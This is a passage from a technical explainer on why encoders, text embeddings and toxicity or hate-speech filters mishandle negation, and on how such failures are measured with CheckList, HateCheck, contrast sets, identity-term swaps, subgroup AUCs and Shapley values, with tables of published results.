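so that u is 1 only if the text contains both "not" and "good", and v is 1 only if it contains both "not" and "bad". The classifier then computes

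[good] − [bad] − 2u + 2v

This gives +1 for "good", −1 for "bad", −1 for "not good" and +1 for "not bad", all correct. But a network that receives the words without their order must give the same score to "It was good, not bad" and "It was bad, not good". The deep averaging network that Yu and colleagues tested has this limitation because it averages the word vectors before its nonlinear layers process them.

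### How attention carries "not" to another word

Most current encoders are transformers, which use an operation called attention to pass information between words. In "The food was not good", for example, attention can pass information from "not" to "good".

Each word starts as a vector that reflects both the word and its position. The network multiplies this vector by three learned tables of numbers to get three new vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query of "good" with the key of every word j in the sentence, including "good" itself:

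e_j = (q_good · k_j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The network converts the results to weights that add up to 1:

α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_i exp(e_i)

Finally it multiplies each word's value by the word's weight, sums the results, and adds the sum to the vector for "good". (Real transformers also multiply the sum by another table and rescale the vectors.) Suppose e is 2 for "not" and "good" and 0 for the other three words. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(0) is 1, "not" and "good" get weights of 0.42 each, and the others get 0.06 each. The new vector for "good" therefore contains a large contribution from "not", which would be missing in "The food was good".

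That contribution alone may not reverse anything. Suppose that one number in a word's vector is +1 for positive words and −1 for negative words, and that attention changes another number from 0 to 1 if "not" applies to the word. The four cases are then:

| Phrase | Polarity of the word | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | 0 |
| bad | −1 | 0 |
| not good | +1 | 1 |
| not bad | −1 | 1 |

A weighted sum of these two numbers leads to the same contradiction as before. But a transformer applies a nonlinear layer after each round of attention, and that layer can combine the two numbers as u and v did. Attention also solves the problem of word order, because its weights depend on position. In "good, not bad", "not" can mark "bad" and leave "good" unmarked.

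*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) traced this process in two open language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models generate text instead of classifying it, but they consist of the same kinds of layers. In a prompt like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", attention first moves the representation of "not" to the position of "amphibian". Attention in the middle layers then carries a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where it makes answers such as "mammal" more probable. The researchers found evidence of this in more than 80% of their examples. The same parts of the network also made the negated concept less probable, but this effect was weaker.

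### Why training need not produce the reversal

Attention makes the reversal possible, but whether a network learns it depends on its training objective. Google's encoder BERT, published in 2018, learned by predicting hidden words in ordinary text. To predict a hidden word after "The food was not good, and neither was the", it helps to know that the text is about a restaurant, but the "not" makes little difference.

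Early tests suggested that such encoders had learned little about negation. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) summarise two tests from 2020, one by Allyson Ettinger and one by Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze, in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*. In both, the models had to predict the hidden last word of statements like "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". The predictions were similar with and without "not", so Ettinger, Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models largely ignored negation.

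That conclusion may be too strong. Thousands of words correctly complete "A robin is not a ...", so the sentence gives a model little basis for ranking one above another, and people seldom write such sentences. Reto Gubelmann and Siegfried Handschuh (2022) instead used short passages whose opening sentence made a certain word either likely or impossible later on. According to Kletz and colleagues, the models predicted the word substantially less often when the passage ruled it out, and Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that the models were sensitive to negation.

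Training on labelled examples can leave the same gap. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, cites a 2020 finding that negation was so rare in the standard datasets for this task that a model could ignore it and still score well. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, cites CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, as evidence that complex negation was also a substantial challenge for commercial sentiment services.

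Zhou and colleagues tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, each pair differing only in a negation, and compared the probabilities of two candidate answers. Without the negation, the models gave the correct answer the higher probability 92 to 97% of the time. With it, the figure fell to 45 to 58%, which is close to guessing. A typical error was to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Adding the negation did shift the relative probabilities towards the correct answer in 95 to 98% of the pairs, but often by too little to make that answer the more probable one. Zhou and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why models can seem both sensitive and insensitive to negation.

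The researchers attribute this to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". When they stopped those layers from passing information between words, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 64 to 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model after seeing the results. Still, accuracy could not have improved this way if the earlier layers had lost the negation. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found that disabling certain attention components in that older, smaller model sharply reduced its sensitivity to negation on one set of sentences but increased it on another, so findings about individual parts of a network may not generalise.

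A toxicity filter can fail in the same way. Suppose the filter flags messages that score above 0.8, and adding "never" to a threat lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.85. The encoder represents the negation, but the filter still flags the message. The small changes in Perspective's scores after someone inserts "not" are therefore compatible with an encoder that represents negation and an output layer that gives it too little weight.

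### How similar a sentence is to its negation

Many programs use an encoder to turn each text into a single vector, called a text embedding, and then compare texts by cosine similarity. Search engines find documents this way. The similarity between a sentence and its negation is often very high. Cao gives the example of a headline, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and compares it with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its own negation. Here are the results for five of the encoders:

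| Encoder | Similarity to the paraphrase | Similarity to the negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-large | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-large | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

People had rated the paraphrase's similarity at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single headline proves little, so Cao repeated the comparison on a large public collection of sentence pairs with human ratings. When people rated a pair as nearly unrelated, the encoders placed the sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence in 99% of cases. Even when people rated the pair as nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the sentence closer to the paraphrase than to the negation in only 77% of cases.

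Long sentences make the problem worse, since one "not" is a smaller part of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one saying that funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 after the researchers negated one of them. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared vectors from older encoders and large language models. They found that negations and antonyms changed the vectors less than they had expected in every model, including the large language models.

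The training of text embeddings helps to explain these figures. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, describe a common method, which gives the encoder a text q, a matching text p⁺ and a number of non-matching texts p⁻. The program adjusts the encoder to reduce

−log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / (exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, p⁻))) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity. The loss is small when q is much closer to its match than to the other texts. In the usual version, the non-matching texts are simply the matches of other, randomly chosen texts. If q is about polar bears, most of them will be about something else, so the encoder can get a low loss from the topic alone. It hardly ever has to separate a sentence from its negation.

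A high similarity score between a sentence and its negation can be reasonable. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are about the same animal and the same property, and a person searching for one may well want to find the other. Cao points out that the usual human ratings of similarity mostly measure shared topic. A cosine of 0.95 between the two sentences is a problem only if a program treats it as a sign that they agree.

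### Whether the negation is missing or hidden

A vector can encode negation even when the cosine barely shows it. Trained weights can separate "good" from "bad" even when their cosine is 0.98, and the same can be true of whole messages. In an invented example with vectors of three numbers, the first two numbers reflect topic and wording, and the third is positive for threats and negative for denials.

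| Message | Vector | Cosine with the first message |
|---|---|---|
| "I will kill you tonight." | (3, 1, 1) | 1.00 |
| "You won't live to see the morning." | (2, 3, 1) | 0.81 |
| "I will not kill you tonight." | (3, 1, −1) | 0.82 |

The denial is slightly closer to the original threat than the reworded threat is. But an output layer with weights (0, 0, 1) scores both threats +1 and the denial −1.

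Cao's experiments suggest that something similar happens in real encoders. He left the encoders unchanged and multiplied each number in their vectors by a weight. To find the weights, he took sets of three texts (a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation) and calculated how much each position k in the vector added to the similarity with the paraphrase, minus what it added to the similarity with the negation. With v_k for the average of this difference, scaled so that the largest is 1, the weight is

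w_k = exp(a × v_k) / Σ_i exp(a × v_i)

where a controls how strongly the method favours the useful positions. In the invented example, multiplying the third number by 3 raises the cosine with the reworded threat to 0.88 and lowers the cosine with the denial to 0.05.

Cao tested this on a benchmark that requires picking the correct paraphrase from three sentences that combine negations and antonyms. For instance, "not bad" may correspond to "good". Eight recent encoders averaged 59.2% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Weights learned from 200 examples raised the average to 73.7%, and using 1,000 examples raised it only to 75.2%. The weights only rescale numbers the encoders already produce, so those numbers must already have contained much of the information. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and the experiment doesn't show whether the encoders lacked the information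 in those cases or stored it in a form that weights on single numbers can't extract. Weights learned from simpler negations improved accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

Another method, probing, trains a small classifier to predict some property of a text from the encoder's vectors, without changing the encoder. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) explains that if the classifier succeeds, the vectors must contain readable information about that property. Kletz and colleagues used 80,000 sentences, half of them with exactly one "not". They trained a classifier to predict whether a sentence contained "not" from the vector of one randomly chosen other word. It was right 72 to 77% of the time with four versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa.

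The encoders do pass some information about "not" to other words, but the researchers got similar results for "often", "big", "house" and "wrote", with accuracies of 75 to 81%. The encoders seem to record the presence of "not" about as well as that of any other common word, but this doesn't mean they reverse the meaning of the sentence. Unless the encoder has already combined the polarity of "good" with the presence of "not", the output layer needs a nonlinear step to do so.

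Two studies that don't concern negation confirm that the cosine is a poor guide to what a trained layer can extract. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, computed three vectors for each sentence and used them in 216 language tests with a simple trained layer. With the Electra encoder, two of the vectors were almost at right angles, but the layer did about equally well with either on tests of word forms, grammar and meaning. With RoBERTa, the vectors were close together, but the results differed widely. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for chatbot personas. In a Llama model, a trained layer distinguished 30 personas with an AUC of 0.97, about 0.20 higher than a method that used cosines. Both studies show that a high cosine doesn't prove that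 information is missing.

### A harder case: searching for images

The evidence is more mixed for programs such as CLIP, which represent images and captions as vectors in the same space so that people can search for pictures with words. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to rank photographs for "a dog" and "no dog", and did the same for other objects. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.94). For queries of the form "no X", a photograph without the object scored higher than one with it only 11% of the time. The figure was 9 to 19% for five versions that other researchers had fine-tuned, most of them specifically for negation.

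To find out whether the negation was missing, the researchers split the vector t of a query into two parts:

t = t_span + t_⊥

The part t_span is the combination of the vectors for the named objects that comes closest to t, and t_⊥ is what remains, including any effect of words like "no" or "and". Multiplying t_⊥ by larger and larger numbers raised the share of correct comparisons for "not A" from 12% to 66%, so the vector contained a usable trace of the negation. This didn't work for "neither A nor B". The right photographs won only 17% of the comparisons when scored by t_⊥ alone, so the trace pointed in the wrong direction.

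*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found a direction for negation in CLIP's vectors and used it to improve searches without retraining. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026), however, argues that subtracting a concept from a query only dilutes it, and that a single vector can't both match what the user wants and reject what they don't. Alshehri and colleagues got around the problem by using CLIP only to estimate the probability p that a photograph contains a dog, then computing 1 − p outside the network. This was right 89% of the time.

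The argument against single vectors applies less to text classifiers. In image search, the vector for a query such as "no dog" has to be closer to every picture without a dog than to any picture with one. A toxicity classifier only needs a set of weights, or a few nonlinear layers, that give different scores to a threat and a denial, because it doesn't have to match the message with anything.

### What retraining gains and costs

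If ordinary training rarely requires an encoder to separate a sentence from its negation, training on examples that do require it should help. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an early attempt to retrain an encoder, MPNet, on negated sentences. Truong and colleagues later retrained the same encoder on more varied data. They had GPT-3.5 negate each of 31,000 sentences in four ways, for example with "not", with "no" or "never", with a prefix such as "un-" or with an antonym, and write two hedged versions of each with expressions such as "probably". The training moved the hedged versions closer to the original and the negated ones further away.

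The effect on individual sentences was large. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The encoder therefore hadn't simply learned to push away every sentence that contains "no". Higher scores are better in all of these tests:

| Test | MPNet | After retraining |
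|---|---|---|
| NevIR (searches that differ in a negation) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR (searches that exclude something) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Cannot (similarity of sentence pairs) | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| M3-Counterfactual (altered medical statements) | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| General classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| General retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

NevIR gives a program two documents and two contrasting queries, and the program must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. MPNet did worse than guessing because an encoder that doesn't distinguish the queries will rank the same document first both times. After retraining, MPNet beat guessing but still failed on most pairs. The 2023 version scored only 18.1 on NevIR, even though it did best on Cannot, which came from the same source as its training data. Learning one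 form of negation evidently doesn't guarantee success with others.

Performance fell in general retrieval, where the topic matters more, but rose in general classification, which is more relevant to filters. Truong and colleagues noticed large gains on the sentiment datasets in particular, so a clearer representation of negation seems to help classifiers as well as programs that compare vectors.

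They also asked a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which of the two documents better matched each query. It scored 74.0 on NevIR without special training. It is much larger than MPNet, but it also processed the query and document together, so attention could connect a "not" in one with a word in the other. An encoder that turns each text into a vector separately can't make that connection.

### Filters that compare messages with harmful examples

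An operator can build a filter without training an output layer by collecting examples of harmful messages, computing a vector for each, and flagging any new message whose cosine similarity to one of them exceeds a threshold. This is convenient because blocking a new kind of abuse only requires another example, but the filter also has the problems of cosine similarity.

If all vectors have length 1, the cosine between a message x and a harmful example h is just h·x, so the filter flags x if

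h·x − t > 0

A trained output layer computes w·x + b, which has the same form as the similarity filter's score. Training chooses the weights w to separate harmful from harmless messages, while the similarity filter uses its example message as the weights. Everything about that message then counts towards a flag, including its topic and wording. In the invented case above, the denial scores higher than the reworded threat, so any threshold that flags the threat also flags the denial. A threshold of 0.8 flags both, and a threshold of 0.815 flags only the denial.

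Adding more harmful examples covers more wordings but does nothing for denials. Adding harmless examples can help. If the filter flags a message only when it is closer to a harmful example h than to a harmless example k, the condition becomes

(h − k)·x > 0

and whatever the two examples have in common cancels out. With the threat as h and its denial as k, the difference is proportional to (0, 0, 2), so the filter flags the reworded threat and passes the denial. But k has to be close to h in topic and wording. If the harmless example is a recipe, the difference will mostly separate violence from cooking.

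Frias audited a related kind of check, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original to confirm that the meaning is the same. One such check, used in a real system, flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it, and it approved all 71. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96. Even the best threshold, chosen with knowledge of the answers, gave a balanced accuracy of only 57%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of changed and faithful rewrites that the check judges correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

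Frias traces much of the problem to the way people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words. In his data, a typical reversal and its original had 72% of their combined distinct words in common, while a full paraphrase and its original had 6%. A measure that responds to wording will therefore rank the reversal as closer to the original. A harm filter that relies on such a measure wrongly flags "I will not kill you tonight", which repeats every word of the threat "I will kill you tonight", and misses "You won't live to see the morning", which repeats only "you".

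The same study also shows that encoders capture more meaning than such results suggest. Reversals moved the vector less than paraphrases in all 180 comparisons when the paraphrases shared little wording with the original, but more in 29 of 36 when Frias held the overlap in wording constant. On pairs with equally high overlap, the two best encoders distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. The encoder in the audited system was close to chance in the matched tests. The exact values are uncertain because each group had only ten pairs and one person did the labeling. Still, if negation never affected the vector, it would be hard to explain why holding overlap constant flipped the result.

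The obvious repairs did not work reliably. Even with the best encoder, the audited check remained at chance on new texts because the overlap in wording still varied. A rule that accounted for the overlap reached a balanced accuracy of 75% on one of the audit's two sets of rewrites, but only 53% on the other, which came from a separate writing session. A model that read both sentences together did no better on the new texts, so attention between two texts may not solve the problem by itself.

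A filter with a trained output layer can do better because it can give little weight to shared wording and more to whatever distinguishes threats from denials. If the operator also trains the encoder, the training can change how attention combines "not" with other words. Both advantages depend on the training examples. A layer trained on thousands of threats and almost no denials is unlikely to give negation any weight, and its developers may not notice. Frias examined the tests that came with four widely used components for comparing texts, and none included a pair of sentences with similar wording and opposite meanings.

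## How failures of polarity are measured

A filter can be right about 99% of messages and still be unreliable on those whose polarity depends on context, because such messages are rare. Researchers therefore write short messages to test these cases, compare messages that differ in a word or two, or examine scores separately for messages about each social group. These methods find errors that don't show up in overall accuracy, but they don't measure how often the errors occur on a real platform.

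### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose that a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. Another 20,000 are harmless but contain a harm word, such as "kill" or a slur. The filter treats the three groups as follows:

| Messages | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Harmless, with a harm word | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Other harmless messages | 970,000 | 0.5% | 4,850 |

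The filter's accuracy is 99.0%, and it flags only 0.9% of the harmless messages. But 9,000 of its 17,850 flags are correct, so its precision is about 50%. Harmless messages that contain harm words make up 2% of the traffic but 45% of the false flags. They are 40 times as likely to be flagged as other harmless messages.

In this invented example, if the filter let through all 20,000 harmless messages that contain harm words, its precision would rise from 50% to 65%. The remaining 4,850 false flags would be on messages without harm words.

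A random test sample is a poor way to find the problem. A sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 20 harmless ones with harm words, and the filter would flag about four of them. It could easily flag one or seven by chance, so the tester might estimate the error rate at 5% or 35% instead of 20%.

### Functional tests

A functional test is a set of short messages that checks one ability, such as handling negation. The tester writes messages whose correct labels are clear, runs the classifier on them and counts the errors. This works for commercial services too, because the tester only needs the classifier's output.

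CheckList is a general method for building such tests. It comes from *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2020 paper by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues that shares its main title with the 2026 paper on Civil Comments. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple messages with known labels, such as "The food is not poor."
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another, and checks that the verdict stays the same.
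- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't require labelled messages, so the tester can apply them to real messages. CheckList generates simple messages from templates such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]." Three negations, four verbs and five things give 60 sentences.

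Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa encoders trained on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of messages that each got wrong, with one example for each test.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
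| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

On ordinary film-review sentences that contained a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. These results did not indicate that BERT would fail 85% of the tests with a negation at the end. Real reviews usually contain other clues to the writer's opinion, which the test sentences lack.

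BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same design and were trained to classify sentiment on the same reviews, but RoBERTa had first been trained on much more ordinary text. Its 7.2% error rate suggests that BERT's failures came from its training rather than from an inability of such networks to represent negation.

Testers find only the weaknesses they think to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a classifier that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance tested an average of 3.2 abilities, while those with a list of suggestions tested 7.5. The team behind Microsoft's service, which already had its own tests for negation, spent about five hours with CheckList and found many errors it hadn't known about.

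### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied functional testing to hate speech. The researchers reviewed earlier work and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee complained that systems flag people who quote someone to call that person out. The researchers used this material to list 59 abilities, and kept 29 of them.

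The tests cover only abilities that can be checked with a single English text whose correct label is clear. This excludes jokes, because people dispute whether they are hateful, and anything that depends on an earlier message. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful messages, and the other eleven contain harmless messages that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants."

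The researchers wrote 3,901 messages, 3,495 of them from 460 templates. Most templates have a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators from a team of ten labelled each message, and at least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. The researchers removed the other 22 messages and all others made from the same templates. This left 3,728 messages, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

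They then tested four classifiers. Two were copies of BERT, one trained on 24,783 tweets (BERT 1) and the other on 99,996 tweets from a different collection (BERT 2). The other two were commercial: Perspective's "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, tested in December 2020, and Two Hat's SiftNinja, tested in January 2021. The tables give the percentage of messages that each classifier labelled correctly.

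| Harmless messages | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent words that look like slurs | 66.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Swearing without hate | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral statements about a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
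| Positive statements about a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Abuse of objects | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Abuse of individuals | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 |
| Abuse of other groups, such as artists | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 98.4 |

| Hateful messages | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
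|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Very negative description | 88.6 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 |
| Dehumanisation | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Implicit insult | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Direct threat | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Call for harm ("we should get rid of ...") | 91.4 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 2.1 |
| Slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Hate with swearing | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
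| Group named in an earlier clause | 87.1 | 80.7 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| Hate spread over two sentences | 85.7 | 70.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Negated positive ("[group] lives do not matter") | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Hate as a question | 80.7 | 75.0 | 99.3 | 9.3 |
| Hate as an opinion | 85.7 | 75.9 | 98.5 | 2.3 |
| Swapped letters | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
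| Missing spaces | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Added spaces | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Digits for letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

SiftNinja correctly left 96.2% of the negated hate unflagged, but mainly because it flagged so little overall, missing 91% of all the hateful messages. A filter that flagged nothing would score 100% on every test of harmless messages, so scores on those tests mean little without scores on hateful messages.

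Perspective flagged nearly all the hateful messages with a negation and nearly all the harmless ones. A classifier that ignored "no" and "not" and flagged messages with a group's name near a violent or negative phrase would produce the same pattern. But HateCheck compares only verdicts, so it can't distinguish a classifier that ignores negation from one that gives it too little weight.

The two copies of BERT had the same design and similar F-scores (0.71 and 0.70) on held-out tweets from their own collections. But BERT 1 correctly classified only 20.6% of the neutral statements about groups, while BERT 2 correctly classified 58.7%. BERT 1 was also right about only 35% of the messages about women, compared with 69 to 74% for the other groups. The training data must account for much of this. The reason both copies failed on negation is less clear. They might have lacked suitable examples or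 failed to learn from them.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten more languages, with 36,582 messages in total. An encoder trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese correctly classified between 10.0% (Hindi) and 43.6% (Mandarin) of the negated hate, and it did poorly even in its three training languages. Annotators disagreed with the intended labels more often than in English. Language experts attributed most of the disagreement to annotators who hadn't followed the guidelines, and the researchers kept the disputed messages.

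### Contrast sets

Templates produce stilted sentences, so another approach is to edit real ones. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the creators of a test collection change some of its examples slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. For an original text x, a contrast set C(x) is a sample of texts x′, with labels y′, from

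{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where d is a measure of distance and ε is a small number. In practice, experts decide what counts as a small change. A classifier is consistent on a set if it gives every text in the set, including the original, the correct label.

The researchers edited 488 film reviews this way. A BERT classifier's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of the pairs. People who took the same kind of test scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edits hadn't made the reviews harder for people to understand.

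A classifier with those two accuracies and unrelated errors would get both versions right in about 79% of pairs (0.938 × 0.842), so the 77.8% is not as bad as it sounds. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) makes this comparison for four language models. On film reviews and HateCheck messages, the share of pairs with two correct answers was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product of the two accuracies. Consistency therefore adds little information to the separate accuracies, although it makes a weakness more visible.

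The edits also test more than negation. In one film review, the editor changed "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" to "creates a deep connection". A classifier could get both versions right by adding up scores for words like "fails" and "deep". Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a weakness but can't prove that a classifier has none.

### Swapping identity terms

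A counterfactual swap replaces one identity term with another and leaves the rest of the message alone. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of toxicity classifiers that label "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. If f is the classifier's score, x_i a message and x_i′ the same message after the swap, the tester can compute two averages over n messages:

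mean difference = (1/n) Σ_i [f(x_i′) − f(x_i)]

mean absolute difference = (1/n) Σ_i |f(x_i′) − f(x_i)|

The mean difference shows whether the classifier scores one group higher overall, while the mean absolute difference shows how much swapping the term changes scores in either direction. If a swap raises one score by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3, the mean difference is 0 and the mean absolute difference is 0.3. The 0.24 for "gay" in the 2025 audit of commercial services is a mean difference.

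The tester doesn't need to know the correct labels, but does need to know that the swap leaves them unchanged, which isn't always true. "Immigrants should go back where they came from" is hostile, but the same sentence about citizens makes little sense. A swap can also miss how a classifier scores combinations of terms. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, a 2022 paper, criticises earlier work for testing mostly short texts or texts with a single identity term. If a message names a religion and a disability, and the tester tries seven terms for each, there are 49 versions to score.

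### Comparing scores across groups

Swaps show how a classifier reacts to altered messages. To find out how it treats the messages that people actually write about a group, a tester can compare their scores with those of other messages. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) does this with three versions of the AUC. Here are invented scores for eight comments:

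| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With the word "gay" | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Other comments | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.7 |

Subgroup AUC uses only the comments that contain the identity term. Both harmful comments with "gay" score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1, a perfect score.

BPSN AUC (for "background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that contain the term with harmful comments that don't. The harmful comment scored 0.7 ranks above both harmless ones with "gay", but the one scored 0.4 ranks below both, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmful comments that contain the term with harmless comments that don't, and is 1 here.

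The classifier can rank comments about gay people correctly among themselves, but it scores all of them too high. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful comment at 0.4 would flag every comment containing the word "gay". The ordinary AUC for all eight comments is 0.875, which shows that something is wrong but not where. On a real platform, where comments about any one group are a small share of the total, the ordinary AUC might not reveal the problem at all.

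AUC has the advantage of not requiring a threshold, but a low value does not necessarily lead to false flags. At a threshold of 0.75, the classifier in the example would flag no harmless comments but would miss two harmful ones. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also lists measures that compare the groups' false positive and false negative rates. These measures describe what users experience more directly, but only at the threshold the tester chose.

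### Dividing a score among words

Word attribution estimates how much each word in a message contributed to its score. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For word i in a message of n words, the Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

S is each subset of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the classifier's score when it receives only those words. The result is the average change in score when word i is added, taken over every order in which the words can be added one at a time.

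Take "I would never kill anyone", and vary only "never" and "kill". Two invented classifiers give these scores:

| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "kill" only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "never" only | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Classifier A's score rises by 0.7 if "kill" is added to the message before "never" and by 0.3 if it is added after, an average of 0.5. Adding "never" lowers the score by 0.4 if "kill" is already there and doesn't change it otherwise, an average change of −0.2. The two averages add up to 0.3, the difference between the full message's score and the score without either word.

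Classifier B gives the same Shapley values as classifier A, but it subtracts 0.2 for "never" wherever the word occurs, while classifier A lowers the score only when there is a "kill" to negate. Shapley values therefore can't show whether a classifier handles negation or merely treats "never" as a harmless word. They are better suited to finding words that raise scores across many false alarms, as the audit did with "kill".

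The calculation also has practical problems. A 20-word message has more than a million selections, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. Many selections, such as "would anyone", are also unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's scores for them may be poor evidence of how it treats normal sentences.

### Whether a classifier applies the same definition to every group

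Wang and Song tested four language models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) on HateCheck in September 2026, asking each for a label and a brief rationale. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%, compared with 69% for Perspective in 2020. HateCheck had been public for years before this test, so the models may have seen some of its messages in training.

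To compare groups, Wang and Song used 421 templates that HateCheck fills in identically for all seven, 325 of them hateful. For each group g they computed an excess error:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) Σ_t [e_tg − (1/6) Σ_(h≠g) e_th]

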